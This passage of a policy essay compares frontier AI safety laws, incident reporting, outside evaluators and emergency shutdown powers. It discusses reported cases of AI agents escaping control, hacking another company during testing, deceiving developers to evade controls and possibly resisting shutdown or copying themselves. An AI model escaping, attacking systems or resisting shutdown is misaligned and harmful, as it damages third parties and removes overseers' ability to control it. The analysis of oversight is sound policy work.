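| **What is the largest fine?** | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Separate limits for first and later violations |
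| **When does it start?** | August 2025 for new models; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes the incident rules for Illinois, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the start dates. The law firm argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will offer the same models everywhere.

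The European safety duties cover models trained with less computation than the American ones do. They normally start at a tenth of California's threshold, whatever the developer's revenue. The developer of such a model must test it, including by attacking it, reduce any serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. In California, a smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish basic facts about it and report critical incidents. But the fines in SB 53 apply only to large developers, so the state can't use them against a smaller company that ignores these duties. New York's fines have the same limit.

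The European and American laws also differ in who can read the safety documents. In California anyone can read a developer's framework on its website, though the company may black out trade secrets or anything that would endanger security. In Europe most of the detail goes to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and the public may see only a summary. Journalists and researchers can therefore do more with the Californian documents, but the AI Office can get more sensitive information because it does not have to publish it.

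California's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reports and update them monthly on any complaint they make. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

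These rules meet only some of the demands in the open letter that OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees published in 2024. They do not cover an employee who goes to a newspaper, and an engineer who discovers a problem outside her own job has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. European law protects some disclosures to the press, for example when the public is in imminent danger.

New York's law is more flexible than California's because the new office can add rules on what developers must report or publish without new legislation. A large developer must file a statement naming its owners and a contact before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. It must also pay a share of the office's costs. The filing requirement is a little like a licence, except that the office can't reject or revoke a filing on the grounds that a model is unsafe.

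Illinois also requires yearly independent audits. Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees them as part of a regulatory shift away from relying on what developers say about themselves.

China's binding rules for public chatbots took effect in August 2023, before any of these laws, but they are mainly meant to control what the public sees. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The chatbot must reflect "core socialist values" and must not encourage people to undermine the state. The rules also cover discrimination, personal data and the protection of children. They do not apply to models that a company uses only internally, so a Chinese developer whose model escaped from an internal test would not have to report it under these rules, though other Chinese laws on cybersecurity might apply.

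### An agent breaks into another company

Suppose a large developer is testing an unreleased model's hacking skills. The model gets onto the internet, breaks into a small software company and copies passwords and private code. Nobody is hurt, and the repairs cost $5 million. The developer finds out on 1 March 2027, when the reporting rules in all three states should be in force.

In California the developer would have to tell the Office of Emergency Services by 16 March, but only if this was a "critical safety incident". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examined this question for the attack on Hugging Face, and its answer applies here too. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm: a model theft that leads to injury or death, a loss of control that does the same, or a catastrophe as the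 law defines it. Five million dollars is half a per cent of the one billion dollars that would count as a catastrophe.

The break-in could still qualify if the model deceived its developer, but only if it meets every part of a complicated definition:

- The model must have used deceptive techniques against the developer to get around its controls. A model that simply found a hole in the test environment may not have deceived anyone.
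- This must have happened outside a test designed to produce that behaviour. The developer was testing for hacking rather than deception, so this condition is probably met. KQED reports that the law excludes such tests altogether, but the wording of the statute fits Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading better.
- The incident must show that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to meet, because a small theft is a long way from mass injury.

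The developer could therefore reasonably decide to report nothing. California's officials took the same view of the real attack. At a hearing in August 2026, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold".

New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their shorter deadline of 4 March probably wouldn't apply either. New York's office might be able to demand more information by writing a new rule, but it would have to do that before the next incident.

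If the model instead disables a hospital's computers and a patient dies, the developer must tell New York and Illinois within 72 hours and California within 15 days, provided the incident counts as a loss of control that caused a death. If more patients are in imminent danger, the developer must alert an appropriate authority in California and New York within 24 hours. The report to California need only include the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether the model was in internal use. The office can pass the report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the public can't obtain it through a records request (CalMatters, 2025). SB 53 doesn't let the office order the developer to do anything.

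A developer that had signed the European code of practice would probably have to report the original break-in. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, so the report would be due by 6 March. They have two days if the model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, ten if somebody dies, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. They must then send updates and a final report.

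This is also in some doubt, because the Act's duties are tied to models that are available in Europe, and this model was not. The real attack was a clearer case in that respect, because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was more than an internal prototype. But the attack happened in July 2026, and the Commission could enforce the rules only from 2 August.

The Commission's powers go well beyond anything in the three states' laws. It can demand documents and test the model, either itself or through experts it appoints. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's sale or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine the developer.

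If a developer's model breaks into another company's systems, neither California's nor New York's law requires the developer to tell that company. Under American frontier AI law, OpenAI could arguably have said nothing about the attack on Hugging Face. A company whose data is stolen may have to report the theft under ordinary data breach laws.

California's disclosure-first law therefore failed to collect evidence about the kind of event legislators needed to know about. A developer must send California a summary, usually every three months, of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risks from using its models internally, and that summary might include a break-in. But Arnold and Llerena warn that requiring companies to report their assessments, without requiring the assessments to be thorough, gives companies a reason to assess less. They propose requiring developers to report dangerous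 surprises and security failures before anybody is hurt, and letting officials demand details.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That is plausible, because the bill would have required developers to report models acting in ways that no user had requested. But the requirement would have applied only to incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a disaster, so the company could still have disputed whether the attack qualified.

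OpenAI now wants a stricter law as well. In August 2026 it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company had not supported SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. The proposal would cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, such as the attack on Hugging Face. It would probably not cover a model that escaped onto the internet without attacking anyone, although such an escape is a useful warning. Still, the request makes it harder for other developers to call the duty unworkable, because one of the largest has asked for it.

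### Eight minutes of revenue

Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, or about $124,000 a minute. At that rate, New York's maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, equals about eight minutes of revenue, as does California's maximum. New York's $3 million maximum for a later violation equals about 24 minutes. A developer that didn't file its ownership statement in New York would face a further penalty of $1,000 a day, which over a year would total $365,000, or about three minutes of revenue.

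The European maximum of 3% would be $1.95 billion on a run rate of $65 billion, or 11 days of revenue. But a run rate is an unaudited projection of a company's recent revenue over a full year. The European fine is based on turnover in the previous financial year, which can be much lower if the company is growing fast. If a developer took in $10 billion last year and now has a run rate of $65 billion, the Commission could fine it at most $300 million.

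A fine deters a company only if it is larger than what the company gains by breaking the rule. In the earlier example, the developer was $4 billion better off releasing the model at once than delaying it for six months. Suppose it had promised six months of testing in its safety framework and then skipped them. California could take it to court for breaking that promise, but a $1 million fine would cancel only a four-thousandth of the gain, and even a $1.95 billion fine would cancel less than half.

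The American laws are stronger than the comparison makes them look. California can fine a company for each violation, and a court might find many. An official finding that a company lied about safety could also drive away customers and help investors sue. Most of the duties are cheap to obey, and few companies would risk a public scandal to avoid publishing a document. The fines are least likely to deter a company when obeying is expensive, such as when it has promised to delay a profitable model. In those cases, the Commission's power to take a model off the market is a much stronger threat, because losing European customers could cost a developer more than any of these fines.

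### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, there is very little enforcement to judge. The laws in New York and Illinois have not taken effect, although New York has opened a website where large developers must register by 1 January. The Commission gained the power to impose fines four months ago, which is a short time for a European investigation, and no fine is publicly known.

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, also without a publicly known fine. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older laws, so the attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not need to show that the break-in met SB 53's definition of an incident. But he must persuade a court that laws written long before frontier AI apply to it.

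From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, with the companies' names removed. If developers interpret "critical safety incident" as the office did in August, the first summary may contain no incidents, even though OpenAI has told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times.

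## Who checks the companies, and who can stop them?

California's first yearly summary can contain only incidents that developers have noticed and reported. Every disclosure law has this weakness, because the company designs the tests, keeps the records and writes the report. An official who reads that a model passed its safety tests can't tell whether the tests were hard or whether the company left out the worst results.

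People outside the companies could examine the evidence. How useful that is depends on who pays the checkers, who chooses them, what they are allowed to see and who reads their findings.

| | Who pays? | Who chooses the checker? | What can it examine? | Who sees the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois' yearly audits, from 2028** | The developer | The developer | Everything it reasonably needs | The state and the public, with redactions |
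| **METR at Anthropic** | METR's donors | Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff can see | The public, with narrow redactions |
| **Accenture at Anthropic** | Anthropic | Anthropic | Less than METR, so far | Anthropic; limited rights to publish |
| **UK AI Security Institute** | British taxpayers | The British government | Whatever each company agrees to show | The company and the government; the public sees some |
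| **California's proposal of November 2026** | The developer | Possibly the state | Models at every stage of development | The state, without redactions |

### Audits required by law

Illinois is the first American state to require audits of frontier developers. Under SB 315, each large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it is following its safety framework. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that a company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before the duty applies, and that the auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft.

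The developer must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that these include unredacted versions of documents that the public sees only in part. According to another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), the auditor then states whether the developer complied and makes recommendations. Within 30 days, a summary and a redacted report must go to the public, the state emergency agency and the attorney general.

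An audit like this would catch a developer that promised in its framework to monitor every hacking test and then didn't. But a developer whose framework never mentions monitoring could monitor none of its hacking tests and still pass. Broken promises are easier to catch when they are precise, so yearly audits may encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks.

California's legislators removed a requirement for audits from SB 53. The audits would have started after a delay to give the "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Two newer California laws are meant to develop that industry. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. SB 813 sets up a system of "independent verification organizations", private bodies that can assess models for safety and risk.

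Another analysis for the California Assembly describes an earlier version of SB 813, under which a state commission would have written two sets of standards. Ordinary auditors would have checked whether an AI system met California's legal requirements. The verification organisations would have been a more select group, able to judge whether a system was substantially safer than the law required. California is preparing for audits, but neither law yet requires frontier developers to undergo them.

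The organisations that check AI companies have business interests too. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an early version. That is a reason for the state, rather than the new industry, to decide who qualifies. It doesn't make the law a bad one, since people who want to check AI companies will naturally support a law that lets them.

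### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can watch training as it happens, talk to staff and look into problems while the evidence is fresh, whereas a yearly auditor mostly sees records. In September Dario Amodei and Sam Altman promised to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei comparing them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

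METR was the first outside evaluator to get employee-level access at Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. If METR disagrees with a redaction, for example because Anthropic has called something embarrassing a trade secret, it may object in public without revealing what the company removed.

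Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, under much the same rules on redaction as METR. So Anthropic has largely kept its promise of editorial freedom to METR, but not yet to SecureBio. It says it will consider giving SecureBio more once the review is finished.

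Anthropic's third evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should be an embedded evaluator at a company with which they do other significant business.

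*An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out Anthropic's own test for evaluators, who should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it. Accenture has yearly revenue of about $70 billion and would survive without Anthropic. But the managers who run the joint business may depend on it for their careers, and they could lose a valuable partner over a damaging report.

OpenAI has moved more slowly. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of neural networks. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks they are credible partners but that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. It also called them a first phase, so it may still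 grant more access. Choosing Transluce was a good sign, because Transluce had publicly linked OpenAI's agents to a failed attempt to hack a government website.

Reuters found that both companies at first wanted a lot of control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Such fears may be legitimate, since details of how a company trained a model can help an evaluator judge its risks but also help a rival copy it.

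### A tester that the state runs

The British government tests frontier models itself. It set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, with £100 million of initial funding, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute's researchers look for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, often before a model is released. They are civil servants, so developers do not pay their salaries and cannot replace them with more lenient testers.

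But British law doesn't require developers to give the Institute access. Companies do so voluntarily, so each of them can limit what the Institute tests and for how long. The Institute isn't a regulator. It doesn't certify models as safe and can't order a company to delay a release. It publishes some of its findings and shares others only with the developer or within government. The government also has its own interests, since ministers want AI companies to invest in Britain and have signed cooperation agreements with several of them.

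The European Union has the opposite problem. The Commission can order a dangerous model off the European market, but its AI Office buys some of the expertise it needs to judge the danger. METR has a contract to advise the Office on assessing loss-of-control risks, and the British institute is one of METR's donors. These public bodies and the companies therefore partly rely on the same small group of experts.

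### How independent is METR?

METR takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept a lot of free access to the companies' models, which it needs for its work. It could probably find the money to pay for this access, but it can't study a company's unreleased models without the company's permission.

METR also has personal ties to the companies. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. He argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. He also considers METR too small for the job. It lists about 25 technical staff on its website, and it now has six people at Anthropic as well as work to do at OpenAI. Olson reports that industry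 sceptics see METR's ties to Anthropic as a reason for competitors to reject METR.

Rif Saurous, who works at METR, acknowledged some of the pressure at a California Senate hearing in October. He said auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that the companies will want to keep working with them. His testimony, which CalMatters reported, is more persuasive than a critic's accusation because he was describing a weakness in his own organisation's position.

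METR has gained freedom over the years. When it first tested GPT-4 and Claude, confidentiality agreements covered everything, and it had no right to tell outsiders what it found. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says those early pilots should not be called audits. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read their reasoning, but each company could approve which non-public evidence METR used. Anthropic no longer requires that approval.

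Gyges says that presenting METR as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to evade oversight. That is hard to reconcile with METR's record, since its report on the Hugging Face attack made OpenAI look considerably worse. But he is right that METR has no authority of its own. It can only publish what it finds, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. A bank supervisor, by contrast, can order the bank to change, and the bank can't dismiss it.

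### What happened to accountants and credit-rating agencies

Other industries have long experience of checkers who depend on the companies they check. American companies with publicly traded shares must pay an outside firm to audit their accounts. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year, after Andersen had approved accounts that hid large debts. In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and required independent directors, rather than managers, to hire them. It also created a public board to inspect auditors. American rules for accountants would probably bar Accenture from auditing Anthropic's accounts because the two companies have a joint business.

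Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the borrowers usually pay the agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that wanted to sell mortgage securities could approach several agencies and hire the one that offered the best grade. The official American inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded.

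An AI evaluator could face similar incentives. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose it earns $10 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five years. Reporting a serious fault would raise its chance of losing the work from 10% to 50%, at an expected cost of $20 million. If it hid the fault, it would have a 5% chance of being found out and losing $100 million. That is an expected cost of only $5 million, so an evaluator that cared only about money would hide the fault.

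One way to change this is to require evaluators to hold a state licence. If losing the licence would destroy a business worth $500 million, hiding the fault would have an expected cost of $25 million, and the evaluator would do better to report it. The state could also assign evaluators to developers. Evaluators would then no longer risk losing work by writing a harsh report, so even a small chance of being caught would be enough to keep them honest. In November, California's government recommended licensing and suggested that the state consider assigning evaluators as well.

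A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports these ideas. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the plants, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so assigning the auditors may not explain all of the improvement. Rechecking a pollution reading is also much easier than rechecking a judgement that an AI model is safe.

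Strict rules on independence would also exclude many qualified evaluators, because most people who understand frontier models have worked for the developers or know people who do. A state that excluded all of them would have few evaluators who could find a subtle fault. It may do better to allow some social ties, make evaluators disclose them, and be strict about money and who does the hiring.

### How an emergency shutdown would work

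An evaluator that finds a serious danger can't stop the company from continuing. In the United States, no frontier AI law gives an official that power either. California might be the first state to create it. In September, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to consider a "kill switch" for dangerous models, though his executive order did not require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*).

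The state published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. California's Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from four experts, who are listed in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). One of them is Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 OpenAI paper on competition and safety. The report contains only recommendations, and none of them becomes law unless the legislature acts.

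UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* and Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* (2026), an account in an Emirati newspaper, describe how a shutdown would work:

1. Each large developer plans ahead with its cloud providers how to stop training, disable agents and cut off access to a model. Independent experts regularly test whether the plan works, and whether a model could resist it or copy parts of itself to other servers.
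2. If something goes wrong, the developer must try to contain it first. It has 48 hours to report most safety incidents and 24 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk.
3. The state can step in if it has strong evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people will lose control of the model, and the company can't or won't act.
4. Officials choose the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat, and complete shutdown is a last resort. The order takes effect immediately.
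5. The developer can challenge the order and ask a judge to suspend it, but has to obey it in the meantime.
6. Officials lift the order when the imminent danger has passed. The Office of Emergency Services then investigates what happened and updates its safety guidance.

The order has to take effect before a court reviews it because agents can do a lot of damage quickly. The attack on Hugging Face lasted only three days. The tests in the first step matter just as much. A lawyer said in Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) that requiring a kill switch is no different from requiring businesses to have fire extinguishers. Like an extinguisher, a kill switch has to be tested to make sure it works. OpenAI's failed when a model escaped in September.

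The power to order a shutdown probably wouldn't have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI didn't trace the attack to its own agents until it was over. The power would be most useful against a company that knew about a danger and refused to stop, perhaps because a rival was close behind. No frontier developer is publicly known to have done that in an emergency, but the state would need to have the power before one did.

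### Mistakes, abuse and copies

Officials could shut down a harmless model, and the mistake would be expensive. A developer with revenue of $65 billion a year takes in about $180 million a day, and its customers may lose even more if their own products stop working. If a shutdown cost them $500 million a day in total, a week would cost $3.5 billion. A 1% chance of preventing a trillion-dollar disaster is worth $10 billion, so officials should order the shutdown in that case, even though 99 such orders in 100 would prevent nothing. A 0.1% chance is worth only $1 billion, so the shutdown would do more harm than good. Officials would have to tell these two cases apart within hours, and nobody can do that reliably yet.

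Using the least restrictive measure would limit the damage. Stopping an internal test is far less disruptive than switching off a product, because no customers are using the model. Internal tests can still cause harm, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face. Officials could therefore halt a test on fairly weak evidence and demand much stronger evidence before interrupting a public service.

Officials could also abuse the power. A governor might threaten to shut down a chatbot that criticises him, or halt a company to help its competitor. Courts could overturn such an order, and the investigation after each shutdown would make a pretext harder to hide. These safeguards are weaker against threats, because a company that gives in never goes to court. Legislators could reduce that danger by giving the power to an agency that the governor doesn't control and requiring it to publish its reasons.

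Some models are also beyond the reach of any order. Al Bayan reports that the Californian experts concede that it is hard to disable models already running on outside servers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, or someone steals them, anyone with enough computers can run the model, and no official can recall the copies. A Californian order would also have little effect on a developer in China.

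But the most capable American models mostly run on computers that their developers own or rent, so an order could still stop many of the most powerful systems. Stopping a model is harder after a company publishes its weights or the model copies itself, which is a reason to act early. A power that officials can use only once a catastrophe is imminent may come too late.

The political prospects are better than they were for SB 1047. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, said he would move quickly with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law", and legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December. Anthropic welcomed the report's work on independent evaluation and has included a halting clause in its own draft bill.

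### Limits set in advance

The California report also recommends a limit on recursive self-improvement, which is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems with little human involvement. This limit wouldn't depend on an emergency. The fear is that people would lose track of how each new model was made, and that faults could pass unnoticed from one model to the next. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and the state could cap that amount if the risk became catastrophic.

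An inspector can at least measure computing power, but it is harder to decide which uses of it should count toward the cap. An engineer who asks a model to fix a bug is using AI to build AI, and so is a company that lets thousands of agents design its next model without supervision. A cap that covered both would slow down ordinary programming, but a company could get around one that covered only unsupervised work by having an employee approve the agents' decisions without reading them. A cap in California alone would also hold back developers there while their rivals elsewhere continued, the same concern that led Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause.

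An international ban would avoid that last problem. In September 2025, as the United Nations General Assembly met, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for, and to make the agreement enforceable. The signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and some employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

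The organisers offered no fixed list, but their examples included bans on AI control of nuclear weapons, on AI systems that improve or copy themselves without human authorisation, and on systems that people can't switch off immediately after losing control of them. California's proposals on shutdown and self-improvement address much the same dangers, though only for one state.

Governments have a few weeks left to meet the deadline, and no such agreement is publicly known. The deadline was ambitious, because arms control treaties usually take years to negotiate. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI, but neither can prohibit anything. The European Union does have some binding red lines. Its AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025, such as harmful manipulation and scoring citizens by their social behaviour. These bans cover how people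 use AI and set no general limit on how powerful or independent a model may become.

A worldwide red line would also need inspectors. A government that agreed not to let AI systems improve themselves would want proof that other countries were keeping to the agreement. Developers in those countries would be at least as reluctant to show trade secrets to foreign officials as Anthropic and OpenAI were to let METR publish theirs.

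## What speaks against binding rules?

A government would probably have to regulate its own developers before it could ask to inspect foreign ones, and the American federal government has so far chosen not to regulate American developers. Opponents of binding rules argue that the companies would shape them to their own advantage, that China would catch up, that the rules would be expensive or mistaken, and that officials can't be trusted with the power. Few people hold all four views, and some are reasons to write a better law rather than none.

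### Would the companies write the rules?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes its own regulation to serve its interests. The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries often want regulation because a government can do things for them that they can't do for themselves, such as keeping out new competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board's creation in 1938.

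An industry often wins contests over regulation because it cares about them more than anyone else does. Suppose five companies split a market of 100 million customers equally, and a rule lets them charge each customer an extra $1 a year. Few customers will write to Congress over that amount, but each company gains $20 million a year, enough to justify hiring a team of lobbyists.

Safety rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors, because much of the cost of obeying them is the same whatever a company's size. If a law required audits costing $10 million a year, a developer with $65 billion in yearly revenue would take in that much in about 80 minutes. A start-up with $20 million in yearly revenue would have to spend half of it on the audits. The large developer might therefore support the law even if it did nothing for safety.

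Some people think Anthropic wants rules that would protect it from competitors. The New Republic quotes David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, as saying that the company runs "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the leading developers "a cartel by any other name". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety to lobby for rules that protect them like a "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Sacks invests in technology companies and Gomez competes with Anthropic, so both have an interest in the matter, but they could still be right.

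### What the companies asked for

One test of the accusation is whether the companies' proposals would hurt their rivals. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. A licence is the kind of barrier Stigler had in mind, although Altman added that the rules shouldn't slow down smaller companies.

Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposed embedded evaluators, international cooperation, and an agreement among frontier developers in democratic countries. The developers would agree on common safety standards and limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that the agreement would need government support, and The New Republic explains that it would otherwise break competition law.

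This proposal best fits Gomez's complaint. If the leading companies agreed to slow down together, they could all spend less on the race and stay in the lead more easily. But the same agreement would also solve the prisoner's dilemma that makes companies rush their releases. Because it could make the companies richer and everyone else safer, we can't tell from the proposal alone which of these Amodei cares about more. A government could reduce the problem by setting the limits itself, after listening to the companies, their rivals and their critics.

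In June 2026, OpenAI published a "blueprint for democratic governance" that proposed making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small federal body that tests models, the main American regulator of frontier AI. In his Los Angeles Times column *Of course the government should regulate AI*, Michael Hiltzik compares this to the lobbying of Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran a cryptocurrency exchange before his conviction for fraud. Bankman-Fried wanted an underfunded agency to regulate his industry instead of a well-funded one that distrusted it. Hiltzik also worries that nearly every AI company belongs to a consortium linked to CAISI's parent agency, but this is weak evidence of industry control, since universities belong to it too. His point about underfunding is stronger, because an agency that can't afford experts will have to rely on the companies' own.

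Anthropic went furthest and wrote a bill. Politico published the leaked draft in October. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that covered developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers, submit to regular review by outside evaluators, and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. The framework behind the bill covers only developers that train very large models and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or an AI research budget above $1 billion.

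These thresholds are the usual answer to Sacks and Gomez. A law that exempts small companies spares them the cost of audits, so it does little to shut them out. The spending test also improves on California's revenue test, which doesn't cover a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet.

An exemption doesn't protect small companies completely, though. Many start-ups build their products on models that larger developers publish for anyone to download. If a law required developers to be able to switch off every copy of a powerful model, they could no longer publish such models. The start-ups would then have to buy access from companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, even if the law didn't apply to them.

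Anthropic's draft contains no such duty. Its weakest part is the rule for when the government could stop a model. The Department of Commerce could act only on a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the department could only ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

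The attack on Hugging Face would have fallen far short of these conditions. A model that was helping terrorists make nerve gas would apparently fall far short too, because chemical weapons aren't on the list. California's experts want a shutdown order to take effect immediately and a court to review it afterwards, whereas Anthropic's draft would require officials to persuade a judge first.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's proposed bill might make it legally harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would also let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator might still worry about whether the developer would hire it again. Stanciuc (2026) reports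 in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise the bill after safety advocates protested.

The draft would also override state laws on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. In June Anthropic had written that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The two positions are consistent only if the bill is strong, and Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it isn't. He writes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic was offering to give up important state laws in exchange for some transparency and little enforcement.

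The draft therefore looks more like an attempt to limit what a government can do to Anthropic than an attempt to shut out rivals. That may also be regulatory capture, though not the kind Sacks alleges, and if the bill is too weak, the remedy is to strengthen it.

### What the companies fought

OpenAI has mostly resisted strict rules, though a company that wanted regulation as a barrier against its rivals should welcome them. In 2022 it lobbied European officials not to put general-purpose systems in the AI Act's high-risk category, Time magazine later reported. It opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and in March 2025 it asked the White House to shield developers from state laws. Its request in August 2026 for a tougher SB 53 is an exception, but it came a month after the attack on Hugging Face, when some tightening was likely anyway.

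Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges, supports light national rules in place of state laws. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up separate funds to support candidates who favour the industry.

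Anthropic took the other side and gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safety rules. It had also endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it, and opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Sacks could say this fits his accusation, because Anthropic does campaign for regulation. But the rules it supported in California apply mainly to Anthropic and its largest competitors.

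Most of the industry's known political money has gone to people who want fewer rules, which suggests that most of these investors and companies expect safety rules to cost them more than any barrier to newcomers would earn them. The danger of capture therefore lies more in a law's details, such as who may halt a model or which agency is in charge, than in the decision to have one. The New Republic adds that the danger continues after a law passes. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but bankers are good at persuading supervisors that a new restriction would bring down the whole financial system, because few outsiders understand finance.

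### Would China catch up?

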